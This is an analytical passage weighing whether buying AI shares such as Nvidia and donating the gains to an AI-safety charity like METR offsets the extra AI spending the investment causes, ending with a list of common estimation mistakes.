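One of them makes investing look worse than it is. When someone buys Nvidia shares on the exchange, none of the money goes directly into the buildout. The middle estimate above is 0.8 cents of extra AI spending per dollar invested, rather than 50 cents. At that rate, a $5 billion purchase would add $40 million in AI spending, and at 50 to 1, an $800,000 donation would offset that.

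The other problems mostly make donating look better than it is. The $2 trillion seems to describe the whole industry's investment rather than Nvidia's, since Goldman Sachs puts the worldwide total at about $1 trillion a year. That doesn't hurt the argument much, because a pause would affect the whole industry. But the 2.5% applies only if AI looks unacceptably dangerous, and the calculation leaves out the probability of that happening. If that probability is 20%, each donated dollar prevents $10 of spending instead of $50.

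The 50-to-1 ratio also can't hold for donations as large as the ones in the example. A 500% gain on $5 billion is $25 billion. At 50 to 1, donating that would prevent $1.25 trillion of AI spending, which is more than the $1 trillion that even a guaranteed pause would prevent. METR has about 35 employees and couldn't use $25 billion. The ratio could still be about right for a small donor.

Finally, Nvidia's past returns are a poor guide to its future ones. Its current share price already reflects much of the expected growth in AI. If AI shares do no better than other shares from now on, the donor will have no extra profit to give away.

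ashl replied that the assumptions about METR were doing most of the work, and that AI companies can also get a lot of influence per dollar. Lobbying against a pause, for instance, might add $20 of AI spending for each dollar a company spends on it. The reply also questioned whether charities that lobby for a pause would get more per dollar than companies that lobby against one. The METR employee answered that METR was only one example, and that the best charity needs to achieve less than 1% of the claimed effect for the argument to work.

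ashl is right that nobody has measured the 50-to-1 ratio. The lobbying argument is weaker, because companies spend most of their extra money on other things. At 20 to 1, a company would have to spend 5% of it on lobbying just to double the harm from an investment. ashl also accepted that investing and then donating could make sense for someone confident of finding a good charity, and maintained only that buying shares has some effect on AI spending. The estimates above support that more modest claim.

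A more cautious calculation starts with the future return. Suppose the Nvidia buyer expects her $10,000 to beat other shares by 2% a year for five years, which would give her about $1,040 extra to donate. Each donated dollar would have to prevent about 8 cents of AI spending to offset the $80 in the middle estimate, and $1.10 to offset the spending in the high estimate. If the early-round investor's return were also 2% a year better, each dollar she donated would have to prevent about $4.30 of AI spending.

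Timing raises these thresholds because the investor adds to AI spending now but donates in five years, when the industry may be much larger. If it grew by 70% a year, $1 of spending then would be the same share of the total as 7 cents today. Each dollar the Nvidia buyer donates would then have to prevent about $1.10 of spending in the middle estimate and $16 in the high one. So the employee's conclusion could well be right for small purchases on the exchange, but by a far smaller margin than a factor of 500. It also holds only if AI shares do better than the alternatives and the investor actually donates the difference.

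### Common mistakes

Some errors can change an estimate by more than the uncertainty in any single input.

- **Comparing the purchase with doing nothing.** An S&P 500 fund is already about 8% Nvidia and 41% other AI-related companies. Someone who moves $10,000 from the fund into Nvidia adds $9,200 to her Nvidia holding but sells $4,100 of other AI shares, so her total AI holding rises by only $5,100.
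- **Counting the same dollar several times.** An AI developer may spend an investor's dollar on renting computing from a cloud company, which uses it to buy chips from Nvidia. All three companies report the dollar, but it buys only one dollar's worth of computing.
- **Mixing up yearly and five-year figures.** If k is already a five-year total, multiplying it by five again makes the answer five times too large. The same happens when someone converts a one-off amount into days as though it recurred every year and grew with the industry.
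- **Using every high value at once.** If each of five unrelated inputs has a 10% chance of being at or above its high value, the chance that all five are is 1 in 100,000.
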